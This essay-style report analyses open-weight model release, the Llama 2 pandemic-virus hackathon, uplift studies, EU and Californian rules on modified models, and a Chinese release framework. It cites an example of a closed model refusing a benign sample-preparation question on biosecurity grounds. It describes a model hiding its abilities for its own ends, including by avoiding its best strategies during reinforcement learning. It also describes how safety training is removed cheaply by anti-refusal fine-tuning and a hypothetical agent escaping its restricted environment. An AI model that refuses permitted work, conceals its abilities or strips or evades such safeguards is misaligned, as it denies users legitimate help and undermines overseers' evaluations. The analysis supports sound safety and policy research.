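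Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" for the adaptation that fine-tuning adds to a model. In small models trained on artificial tasks, deleting a few weights often removed the wrapper and restored the original behaviour. When an ability seemed to have disappeared after fine-tuning, a few more steps of training on the original kind of data brought it back. They found supporting evidence in a language model trained on simple children's stories. Models that companies train on far more data may behave differently.

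The definition is useful in worst-case tests because a fine-tuned model that has learned only a shortcut can score higher without giving an attacker much help on a new problem. Evaluators should therefore test the model on problems that differ from the training examples, whether they describe the gain as revealed or conferred.

### Attackers and the model's own conduct

Safety researchers worry both about people misusing a model and about what a model might do by itself once it is in use, so they distinguish two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous performance that a human adversary could get from a model by modifying it or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous performance that might be unlocked by something the model encounters in use.

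When evaluators test whether people could misuse a model, they can teach it something during the test without making the result less valid, provided that real attackers could do the same. This is why OpenAI could assume a well-funded attacker and train gpt-oss on whatever such an attacker might use. But when evaluators test what a model might do on its own, the same training can lead them to credit it with a skill it would never otherwise have had.

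Suppose a company wants to run a model as an agent on its own servers and tests whether the model can escape its restricted environment. The model succeeds in 2% of trials, and in 60% after fine-tuning on 5,000 worked examples. If the skill was latent, some unusual input might raise its success rate to 60% in normal use. If the examples taught the skill and nothing in the company's use of the model would teach it, the 60% result is weak evidence about the model the company plans to run. An attacker with the weights and the same examples reaches 60% in both cases.

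Two models could both reach 60% after this training even if only one had the skill beforehand. A cautious company might still use the 60%, since overestimating a danger seems safer than underestimating it, but it would then have no reason to prefer the safer model and might reject both.

Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out abilities that someone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning, so a model might lack an ability by their definition and still be dangerous to release.

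An evaluator may also make the opposite error and fail to bring out an ability that the model has. In a summary of their work, Roger and Greenblatt give reasons why this could be more likely in a model that hides its abilities for its own ends. Their password-locked models were trained directly on examples of good performance, which may have made the ability easier to restore. A model that was hiding an ability might also influence how far its training carried over to other tasks. During reinforcement learning, it could avoid its best strategies so that training never reinforced them. Roger and Greenblatt still expected a modest number of good demonstrations to bring out the ability in most cases.

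An ability that neither evaluators nor attackers can bring out adds nothing to human misuse for now, but the model might still use it. Extractable capability can therefore underestimate what a model might do by itself, and it can overestimate it when the test has taught the model something. The view that it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability is strongest for misuse by people, where evaluators and attackers can do the same things to the same weights. It is much weaker for the model's own conduct, which depends on what the model can already do and what it will encounter in use.

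Releasing the weights complicates this, because the people who run a model may have trained it further. A security firm could fine-tune the model on those 5,000 examples for legitimate testing and then use the result as an agent. That version could use the skill by itself, even though the original never had it. The original developer has to consider such versions before release but can't know what everyone who downloads the model will teach it.

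## Early claims about Llama 2 and pandemic viruses

People who warn about a released model rarely know what its weights contain, unlike the researchers who password-locked their own models. They may think an ability came from the weights when it came from somewhere else. A 2023 study of Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights, is an early example.

### The 2023 study

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked whether publishing the weights of more capable models would help people obtain viruses that could start a pandemic. The group, from MIT and SecureBio, recruited 17 people for a hackathon, some with no expertise in biology and others who were graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant posed openly as a terrorist to the models and spent one to three hours trying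 to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because people today have some immunity to it, so it probably wouldn't spread.

The participants used two models side by side. "Base" was Meta's ordinary chat version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. "Spicy" was a copy that another developer had fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. Gopal and colleagues then fine-tuned it again on published virology papers. They put the cost of the anti-refusal training at $200 and the virology training at about $20. Renting the computing power to train Llama 2 would have cost roughly $3 million to $6 million.

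Gopal and colleagues wanted to forecast what would happen if a developer released a much more capable model with near-perfect safeguards. Llama 2's safeguards were far from perfect, so the researchers told participants to make only plainly malicious requests, which even Llama 2 would recognise. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely.

Base almost always refused, while Spicy almost always tried to help. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the time available, but one person came very close. The researchers asked Spicy themselves about what participants had missed, and report that it could answer if asked in the right way. They also report that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Someone who can do that probably needs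 the model less than a beginner does.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses. They thought openly releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good.

The comparison between Base and Spicy supports a narrower claim about what anti-refusal training reveals. The researchers say that Base had the same abilities and that a user willing to jailbreak it could access them. This part of the study has held up well, as the TamperBench results show.

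### The missing comparison

The study had no group that used only internet search, so it could not show what either model added beyond internet search. Participants could also search the web while using the models, and the researchers had compiled their checklist of necessary information from online resources and scientific publications.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this the main objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the evidence that open models help bioterrorists. 1a3orn argues that a case against open models has to show both that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere and that lack of information is what stops them. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

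Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing in the paper that they did not claim the information was otherwise unattainable. They argued that a model makes a difficult subject quicker to understand and helps people judge whether a plan is feasible, so more people may attempt it. 1a3orn answered that this is an argument about future models, so an experiment on Llama 2 was irrelevant to it, and that one could have made the same argument against search engines if good web search had not been invented until 2020.

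In online discussions, a member of the team conceded that a search-only group, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous. The same researcher agreed that the study did not establish that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a good model acts as a cheap expert tutor. The researcher suggested that doubters ask themselves whether they would bet on models having almost no effect on ordinary biology research. A SecureBio colleague wrote in *Public Weights?* (2023) that it seemed unclear which message the paper was meant to communicate.

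The bet is a fair challenge to someone who thinks models will never matter, but it doesn't measure how much they matter. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't.

### Controlled studies up to 2026

The largest such laboratory comparison is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

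Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. People succeeded most often at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

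Four novices in this study completed a demanding sequence of laboratory work with AI models, but slightly more did so with search alone. Without the search-only group, a reader could easily have credited the models for the four successes. Participants' impressions were also a poor guide to how much the models helped. As the weeks passed, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. This makes the survey at the end of the Llama 2 hackathon weaker evidence.

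A study of computer-based work found a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with one on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes a question. Comparing model users with a search-only group, as critics asked, can therefore strengthen a warning as well as weaken it.

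Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer one explanation for the gap between these studies. With co-workers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they re-examined the chat logs and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants with access to models as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. The others had often received bad advice from a model. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

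Poor advice therefore explains part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because those who got past the bad advice were perhaps also more able. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current model.

There is less evidence on particular open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The participants did no laboratory work.

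Complete novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Scientists at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a trial in which most novices fail is weak evidence of what the larger group who have taken a few laboratory courses could do.

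### Where the credit goes wrong

A study with four groups could have separated most of what the Llama 2 study ran together. These scores are invented:

| What participants can use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 30 |
| Web search and the original model | 32 |
| Web search and the model after anti-refusal training | 40 |
| Web search and the model after anti-refusal training and training on virology papers | 46 |

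The final model adds 16 points. At least 10 of them come from the original weights, since the model added that much before it was trained on the papers. The other 6 may come from the papers, though training on them could also have brought out things the model already knew. An evaluator who credits the original weights with all 16 points may therefore be counting what the fine-tuning data supplied.

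Critics suspected that the first version of the Llama 2 paper made this mistake. It described a model fine-tuned on virology papers and attributed the dangerous answers to the release of the weights. In the second version, Gopal and colleagues said that the virology training had not appreciably improved the model. 1a3orn pointed out in *Propaganda or Science* that the paper included no experiment comparing the model before and after that training.

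1a3orn also concluded that if virology papers add so little, developers could safely release models trained without virology. This doesn't follow. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included many of the same papers, or similar ones, in which case training on them again would add little. A model pretrained without any virology could gain much more.

Crediting the weights with all 46 points is another mistake, because 30 of them were available to anyone with a web browser. The Llama 2 study could not rule this out. A good baseline should measure how long people take and how often they succeed, since information can be public and still hard to use. It should arguably also include the closed models that people can already use. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite their safeguards.

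Only the mistake about fine-tuning data depends on the difference between revealing and conferring a capability. The mistake about free information concerns marginal risk. An attacker who can download the papers and spend $20 gains the full 16 points over web search, however many of them fine-tuning revealed rather than conferred.

A higher test score may also reflect no useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test they used for their filtered models, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full test, so someone who knew no biology could have come within about four points of it. Tricks like this may be why training the filtered models on false biology papers often raised their scores.

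The effect on how we read a score can be large. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and gets a share g of the others right by guessing or by a trick. Its score is then

s = k + (1 − k) · g, which gives k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If a model scores 60% and we assume blind guessing (g = 0.25), we estimate that it can answer about 47% of the questions from knowledge. If it has learned to pick the longest option (g = 0.46), the estimate falls to about 26%. For a model that scores 46%, the two estimates are 28% and zero. The formula assumes that picking the longest option works equally well on every question the model can't answer, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

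Even if a model has real knowledge, that knowledge may not reach the user. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking what every safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The Llama 2 study measured compliance with malicious requests, which supports a claim about how cheaply people can remove refusals.

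### What the mistakes cost

If a developer withholds a model because its danger was overstated, researchers lose a tool. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes putting one question, about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, to several leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. One question with one judge isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that biologists already get help from open models that a more cautious closed model refuses to give.

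The charge that overclaiming keeps useful models from the public is mostly hypothetical in the case of the Llama 2 study. Developers went on to publish far more capable open models, so there is little sign that the study had this effect.

Overclaiming can also lead to the wrong safeguard. A developer who thinks a dangerous ability came from pretraining may filter the training data, but if the ability came from papers that a user added later, the user can add them to the filtered model too. If the papers are easy to find and the hard part is getting materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA may do more good, because it works whether the buyer learned what to order from a model or from a textbook. A developer who mistakes a test-taking trick for knowledge may spend money trying to remove knowledge the model never had.

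The damage to credibility is easier to document. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Much of the evidence led back to one earlier experiment by the same circle of researchers, which also had no search-only group. 1a3orn suggests that their shared funder, Open Philanthropy, may have wanted studies that could only support restrictions. That accusation goes well beyond the evidence, and a commenter noted that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. But the objection to the experiments was sound, and it gave people who already distrusted such warnings a good reason to dismiss later ones.

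### If release can't be undone

Defenders of strong warnings can reply that releasing a dangerous model is a worse error than withholding a safe one, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back a released one. Developers also may not get conclusive evidence that a model is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted in Zhang's paper on profiling attackers, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but can't show that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

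The possible harm is also very large. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". The post puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, so an added chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic. The post acknowledges that its estimate is quite uncertain, but even an expected 30,000 deaths a year would justify a lot of caution.

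It justifies caution at a low probability of danger, which is different from reporting a high one. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and D the cost of a delay long enough to find out. Waiting is better when

p · H > D, or p > D / H

If H is 1,000 and D is 5, waiting makes sense whenever p is above 0.5%. H already includes irreversibility, since it would be much smaller if the developer could recall the weights after the first sign of trouble. An evaluator who believes p is 1% has a good enough case for delay. But one who believes p is 0.1% and reports 1% to be safe counts the same caution twice, and causes a delay that loses 5 to avoid an expected harm of 1.

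The reply is strongest when a model would be the first of its kind released publicly, a delay would do little harm, and further tests are likely to settle the question. It is much weaker when equally capable weights are already available. Llama 2 was already public when Gopal and colleagues tested it, so a warning could affect only later releases. Caution can also be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

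How often evaluators issue such warnings also matters. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and evaluators warn about all of those and about 10% of the harmless ones. A model that receives a warning then has a 34% chance of being dangerous (0.05 / 0.145). If more cautious evaluators warn about all the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones, the chance falls to just under 10% (0.05 / 0.525). A government that acts only when the chance is above 20% would heed every warning from the first group of evaluators but ignore every warning from the second, including those about dangerous models.

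## Who answers for a modified model under EU and Californian rules

The European Union has a rule for who is responsible when someone modifies a published model. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but it never took effect. Both rules assign duties mainly by how much computation the modification used.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when someone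 who does this becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original presents systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.

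Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties can be light because they cover only the modification. A modifier who publishes the result under a free and open-source licence is also exempt from most documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk. Someone who heavily retrained an ordinary open model and published it under such a licence would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of the new data, neither of which requires testing for dangerous abilities. If the original model presented systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

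The rule doesn't apply to a provider's own further training, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's life. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) describes a second test that was in the consultation draft but not the final version. Under that test, a modifier would also have become a provider by taking a model's total compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. If a company added 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model that took 9 × 10²⁴, the total would pass 10²⁵ and meet the draft test, but the addition would be only 22% of the original compute, below the final rule's threshold of a third.

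The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the rule on modifiers.

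### The biology attack and the threshold

The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion. Both runs involved a model of the same size, so we can compare the tokens directly:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.06%

A third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attack used. The original model might not count as general-purpose, because its training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations (at six per parameter per token), less than a quarter of the 10²³ threshold.

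A better-funded modifier could pass the threshold, since a third of the computing that trained gpt-oss-120b would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker and the biology start-up in METR's example might both be able to afford this. The rule could apply to the start-up, which publishes its new weights. But an attacker who keeps the modified model private isn't a provider, however much computing the attack takes, because a provider has to place a model on the market.

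The threshold of one third of the original compute is only an indication, so in principle the Commission could decide that a $50 modification had significantly changed a model's capabilities. The distinction between revealing and conferring a capability might then matter legally, because someone who had only removed refusals could argue that the model's capabilities were the same as before. This argument would probably fail, since a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself. It may also never come up, because according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute.

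*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also points out that the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, so it is unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all.

### California's derivatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have applied to "covered models" that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's full duties.

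For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the European threshold of one third. But the Californian threshold was a fixed number of operations, so for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations it would have been only 3% of the original compute, while the European threshold would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for what the bill called derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

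The definition of a fine-tuned derivative covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, mentioned no cost condition when it summarised the July 2024 version. At $2 an hour for a chip averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Read literally, then, the definition included only fine-tuning that used between about 7% and 30% of the operations in a 10²⁶-operation training run. It excluded the $200 anti-refusal training of Llama 2 and anything else that most people could afford. This may have been a drafting mistake, since it would be odd to include unmodified copies and leave out nearly all fine-tuned ones.

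The testing duties were broader. Before training a covered model, its developer had to describe in detail how its tests would assess the risks of "post-training modifications". The bill defined these as changes to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, and the removal of safeguards, and it set no minimum cost for a change to count. The developer also had to review its safety protocol every year. However, it had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, which excludes weights that other people have downloaded.

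An early draft came closer to addressing the distinction between revealing a capability and conferring one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the draft's definition covered hazardous capabilities "even if they would not manifest but for fine tuning". The word "manifest" suggests that the capability is already there, but the definition didn't require anyone to show that the original model had it.

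Under the final bill, a model's contribution to a harm did matter. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms from a model combined with other software if the model hadn't materially contributed to what that software could do. These exclusions are closer to a test of marginal risk than to a distinction between latent and new abilities.

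SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, dropped both the category of derivatives and the $10 million threshold. It still classifies models by compute, and the compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a "frontier model".

### Why lawmakers measure size

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but notes that companies can estimate it fairly easily. A rule based on whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability would be harder to apply, because a regulator would have to find out what the original weights contained. Researchers struggle to do this even with full access to a model, as the experiments on Evo 2 and the sandbagging models showed.

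But size is a poor guide to risk. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, write that modifiers can increase risk by improving a model's capabilities or by compromising its safety features. Compromising safety features can be extremely cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, and calls the gap in the European rule a "regulatory blind spot".

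Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it passed the threshold or if the review found a major risk. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If compute were the only test, nobody would have to assess the result, since the organisation wouldn't count as a provider and the original provider had no part in the fine-tuning.

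This would be an improvement for companies that try to comply. It also makes no distinction between revealing and conferring a capability, since any modification that creates or amplifies a major risk would count. But the review relies heavily on inspecting the fine-tuning data, and data that looks harmless can have harmful effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, and a company that checked only its data would have found nothing wrong.

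### Equal risk and unequal blame

The distinction may still matter to blame, even though the law ignores it. Suppose three hypothetical companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each publish a model from which 400 would-be attackers can get the same dangerous ability for $100. Ash deliberately trained its model on the dangerous subject because it wanted to sell the model to specialists. Birch never sought the ability, but left hazardous papers in its pretraining data and relied on refusal training. Cedar filtered the papers out, but a stranger then published a dataset that teaches the ability to Cedar's model.

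The risk is the same in all three cases, but most people would probably blame Ash most and Cedar least. Ash supplied the ability, Birch left it in place, and Cedar supplied a model that someone else could train to have it. The attacker's wrongdoing can't explain the difference in blame, because in every case a malicious person has to choose to use the model.

Foreseeability explains some of it. Ash and Birch knew, or could have found out, what they had trained on, and the removal of refusals from open models is entirely predictable. Cedar couldn't have known about a dataset that didn't exist yet, but it could have known that people fine-tune open models on scientific papers, as Gopal and colleagues did with Llama 2 in 2023. Cedar can hardly claim surprise if the stranger's dataset is a collection of public papers, though it has a much better excuse if the dataset came from a laboratory's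 unpublished records.

Another of the Commission's reasons for giving safety duties to large-scale modifiers is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the systemic risk. This makes sense for a company that retrains a model on an enormous scale, but compute is again a weak proxy for how foreseeable the change in risk is. The effects of a small run on secret data may be harder to predict than those of a large run on ordinary web text. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung add that the modifier may know too little about the original model to identify the risks.

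### The cost of prevention

A developer can filter its own data but not a stranger's. One common way to judge carelessness is to compare what a precaution would have cost with the harm it would have prevented. If B is the cost of the precaution, H the expected harm without it and H′ the expected harm with it, the developer should take the precaution when

B < H − H′

Suppose each model has an expected harm of 100. Birch could have filtered its data at a cost of 2, which would have lowered the expected harm to 20 if nobody else had suitable training data. Birch was careless not to spend 2 to prevent 80. Cedar has already filtered its data, so its only remaining precaution is to withhold the model. If withholding it would lose benefits worth 300 to prevent an expected harm of 100, Cedar was right to publish.

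If the benefits are worth only 60, Cedar should have withheld the model and deserves some blame for publishing it, even though it never supplied the dangerous ability. If the ability comes from general skill in chemistry or programming, Birch may be unable to remove it without making the model much worse at legitimate work. It is often, but not always, easier for a developer to prevent a latent ability than one a stranger adds.

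One complication supports the view that the distinction doesn't matter. Suppose the stranger's dataset works just as well on Birch's model, and can teach the ability to a filtered version of it for the same $100. Filtering would then have prevented no deliberate misuse, so Birch can say that its failure to filter made no difference to attackers. Filtering matters most against attackers when it raises their costs, and in that case leaving the ability in place also increased the risk.

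This doesn't fully excuse Birch. When it published the model, it may have had no reason to expect that anyone would produce the dataset. It took a chance that a careful company wouldn't have taken, and later events happened to make its carelessness irrelevant to attackers. Because blame depends on what a developer could have known when it acted and risk depends on what attackers can do, the two can differ even when attackers need the same resources. Filtering might also have prevented accidents, such as a hospital restoring a suppressed ability while fine-tuning the model.

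### The developer's duty before release

A critic can reply that none of this matters to a company deciding whether to publish a model. If a modification is cheap and foreseeable, the developer should take it into account, whether it reveals a capability or confers one. The critic's reason is that nobody else has a comparable chance to prevent the harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that licence terms do little to control a model after release. They cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

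Hacker and Holweg make a related argument for regulating original developers, based on the legal idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. One developer can often address a risk at the source for less than a thousand companies would spend addressing it separately. But when somebody adds an ability later, the least-cost avoider may be the person who publishes the dataset used to add it, or the website that hosts that dataset.

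The reply seems right about what developers should do before release. Cedar should test whether cheap fine-tuning on public papers would make its model dangerous, just as Birch should test what its model does without refusals. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes similar tests for models with systemic risk. But the reply doesn't show that both companies deserve the same blame if something goes wrong. Their responsibility can differ even if they had the same duty to test, because Birch also supplied the dangerous knowledge.

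To divide responsibility that way, a court would need to know where the ability came from. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing whether it produces the same harmful output. If the original behaves well under standard test conditions, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to whoever customised the model. They make exceptions, for example when the original provider failed to warn about known limitations. Anyone who has kept an open-weight model's original weights can run this test.

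For dangerous abilities, though, testing under standard conditions would often give the wrong answer. Birch's original model would pass because it refuses hazardous questions, as the released gpt-oss did, and whoever removed the refusals would be blamed. A fairer test would first remove the refusals and make a modest effort to elicit the ability, without using new hazardous material. If the ability appeared, the original developer would have to explain why it was there. If it didn't, the court would have better grounds, though not proof, for examining the role of the people who supplied the data.

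### When another company's model does the teaching

The supplier of the data may be an AI company. In 2026, researchers found that training open-weight models on harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded closed model improved their ability in hazardous chemistry, closing about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model. Some of that improvement might come from abilities the open models already had, and some from the closed model's answers.

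The closed model's developer is then a contributor, although it published no weights and its safeguards let nothing overtly dangerous through. Its share of the blame should probably be small at first, because it would be hard to prevent this without refusing many ordinary chemistry questions, which would hurt legitimate users considerably. The open model's developer also has a partial excuse, since it could not have filtered out answers that another company's model had not yet written. Reviewing the fine-tuning data might not reveal the problem either, because the answers look harmless.

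Under the European rule for modifiers, the modifier is the person doing the fine-tuning, so the rule doesn't assign responsibility to the closed model's developer. SB 1047 would have gone somewhat further by requiring a covered model's developer to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to make dangerous modifications. But the bill counted only modifications to another covered model or a derivative of one, so helping to train a smaller open model would not have qualified. Now that the chemistry result is public, closed-model developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen their models contributing in this way.

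## Setting release thresholds by what others can extract from the weights

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model before anyone else has modified it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that evaluators judge an open-weight model by how capable an outsider with ample resources could make it by fine-tuning, rather than by what it does as released. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

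Evaluators can test a private model as the company runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but for an open model they have to estimate the most that anybody could get out of the weights. The rule is the same whether fine-tuning would reveal the ability or confer it. Two models that reach the same dangerous level after fine-tuning get the same treatment, even if one learned the skill in pretraining and the other would learn it from an attacker's data. This is close to the argument that the distinction makes no difference to risk, except that the rule doesn't mention cost.

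Concordia AI and Z.ai return to the distinction when they discuss safeguards. They recommend filtering hazardous text out of the training data because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. But someone may still be able to teach the model that capability. By their own rule, filtering helps only if it puts the capability out of reach of the actor they have in mind.

### Four kinds of actor and three zones

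The framework describes four kinds of people who might use the weights:

| Actor | Means |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Ready-made software and published jailbreaks; they don't alter the weights |
| Skilled developers | A single computing node and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models |
| Professional teams | Enough engineering capacity to fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it |
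| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's |

A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Since a developer can't release weights to some of these groups and keep them from others, Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of as-released capability than private ones.

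Evaluators could easily count fine-tuning twice when applying a release threshold. Suppose a score of 70 is dangerous and fine-tuning usually adds 15 points. An evaluator can fine-tune the model and compare its score with 70, or test the model as released and compare its score with a lowered threshold of 55. A model that scores 45 as released and 60 after fine-tuning passes either test, but it fails if the evaluator compares the fine-tuned score with the lowered threshold. Some reduction may still make sense after fine-tuning because nobody can monitor how people use an open model, but that is a separate reason and probably calls for a smaller reduction.

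Lowering the threshold is also a poor substitute for fine-tuning the model. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them, so no sensible threshold would have flagged the model.

The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from versions that others have uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release or access only for approved researchers. A model goes into the red zone if it crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome that a companion document specifies for fields such as biological threats and cyberattacks. The developer must then suspend or postpone the release.

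The yellow zone fits open models poorly because most of its precautions stop working once the weights are public. If a developer uses a staged release to gain time, the model should qualify as green by the time the developer publishes everything. It could qualify because further tests were reassuring, or because society had become better able to withstand and recover from harm, which is part of the framework's threshold. The same model could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next.

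### The staged release of GLM-5.3

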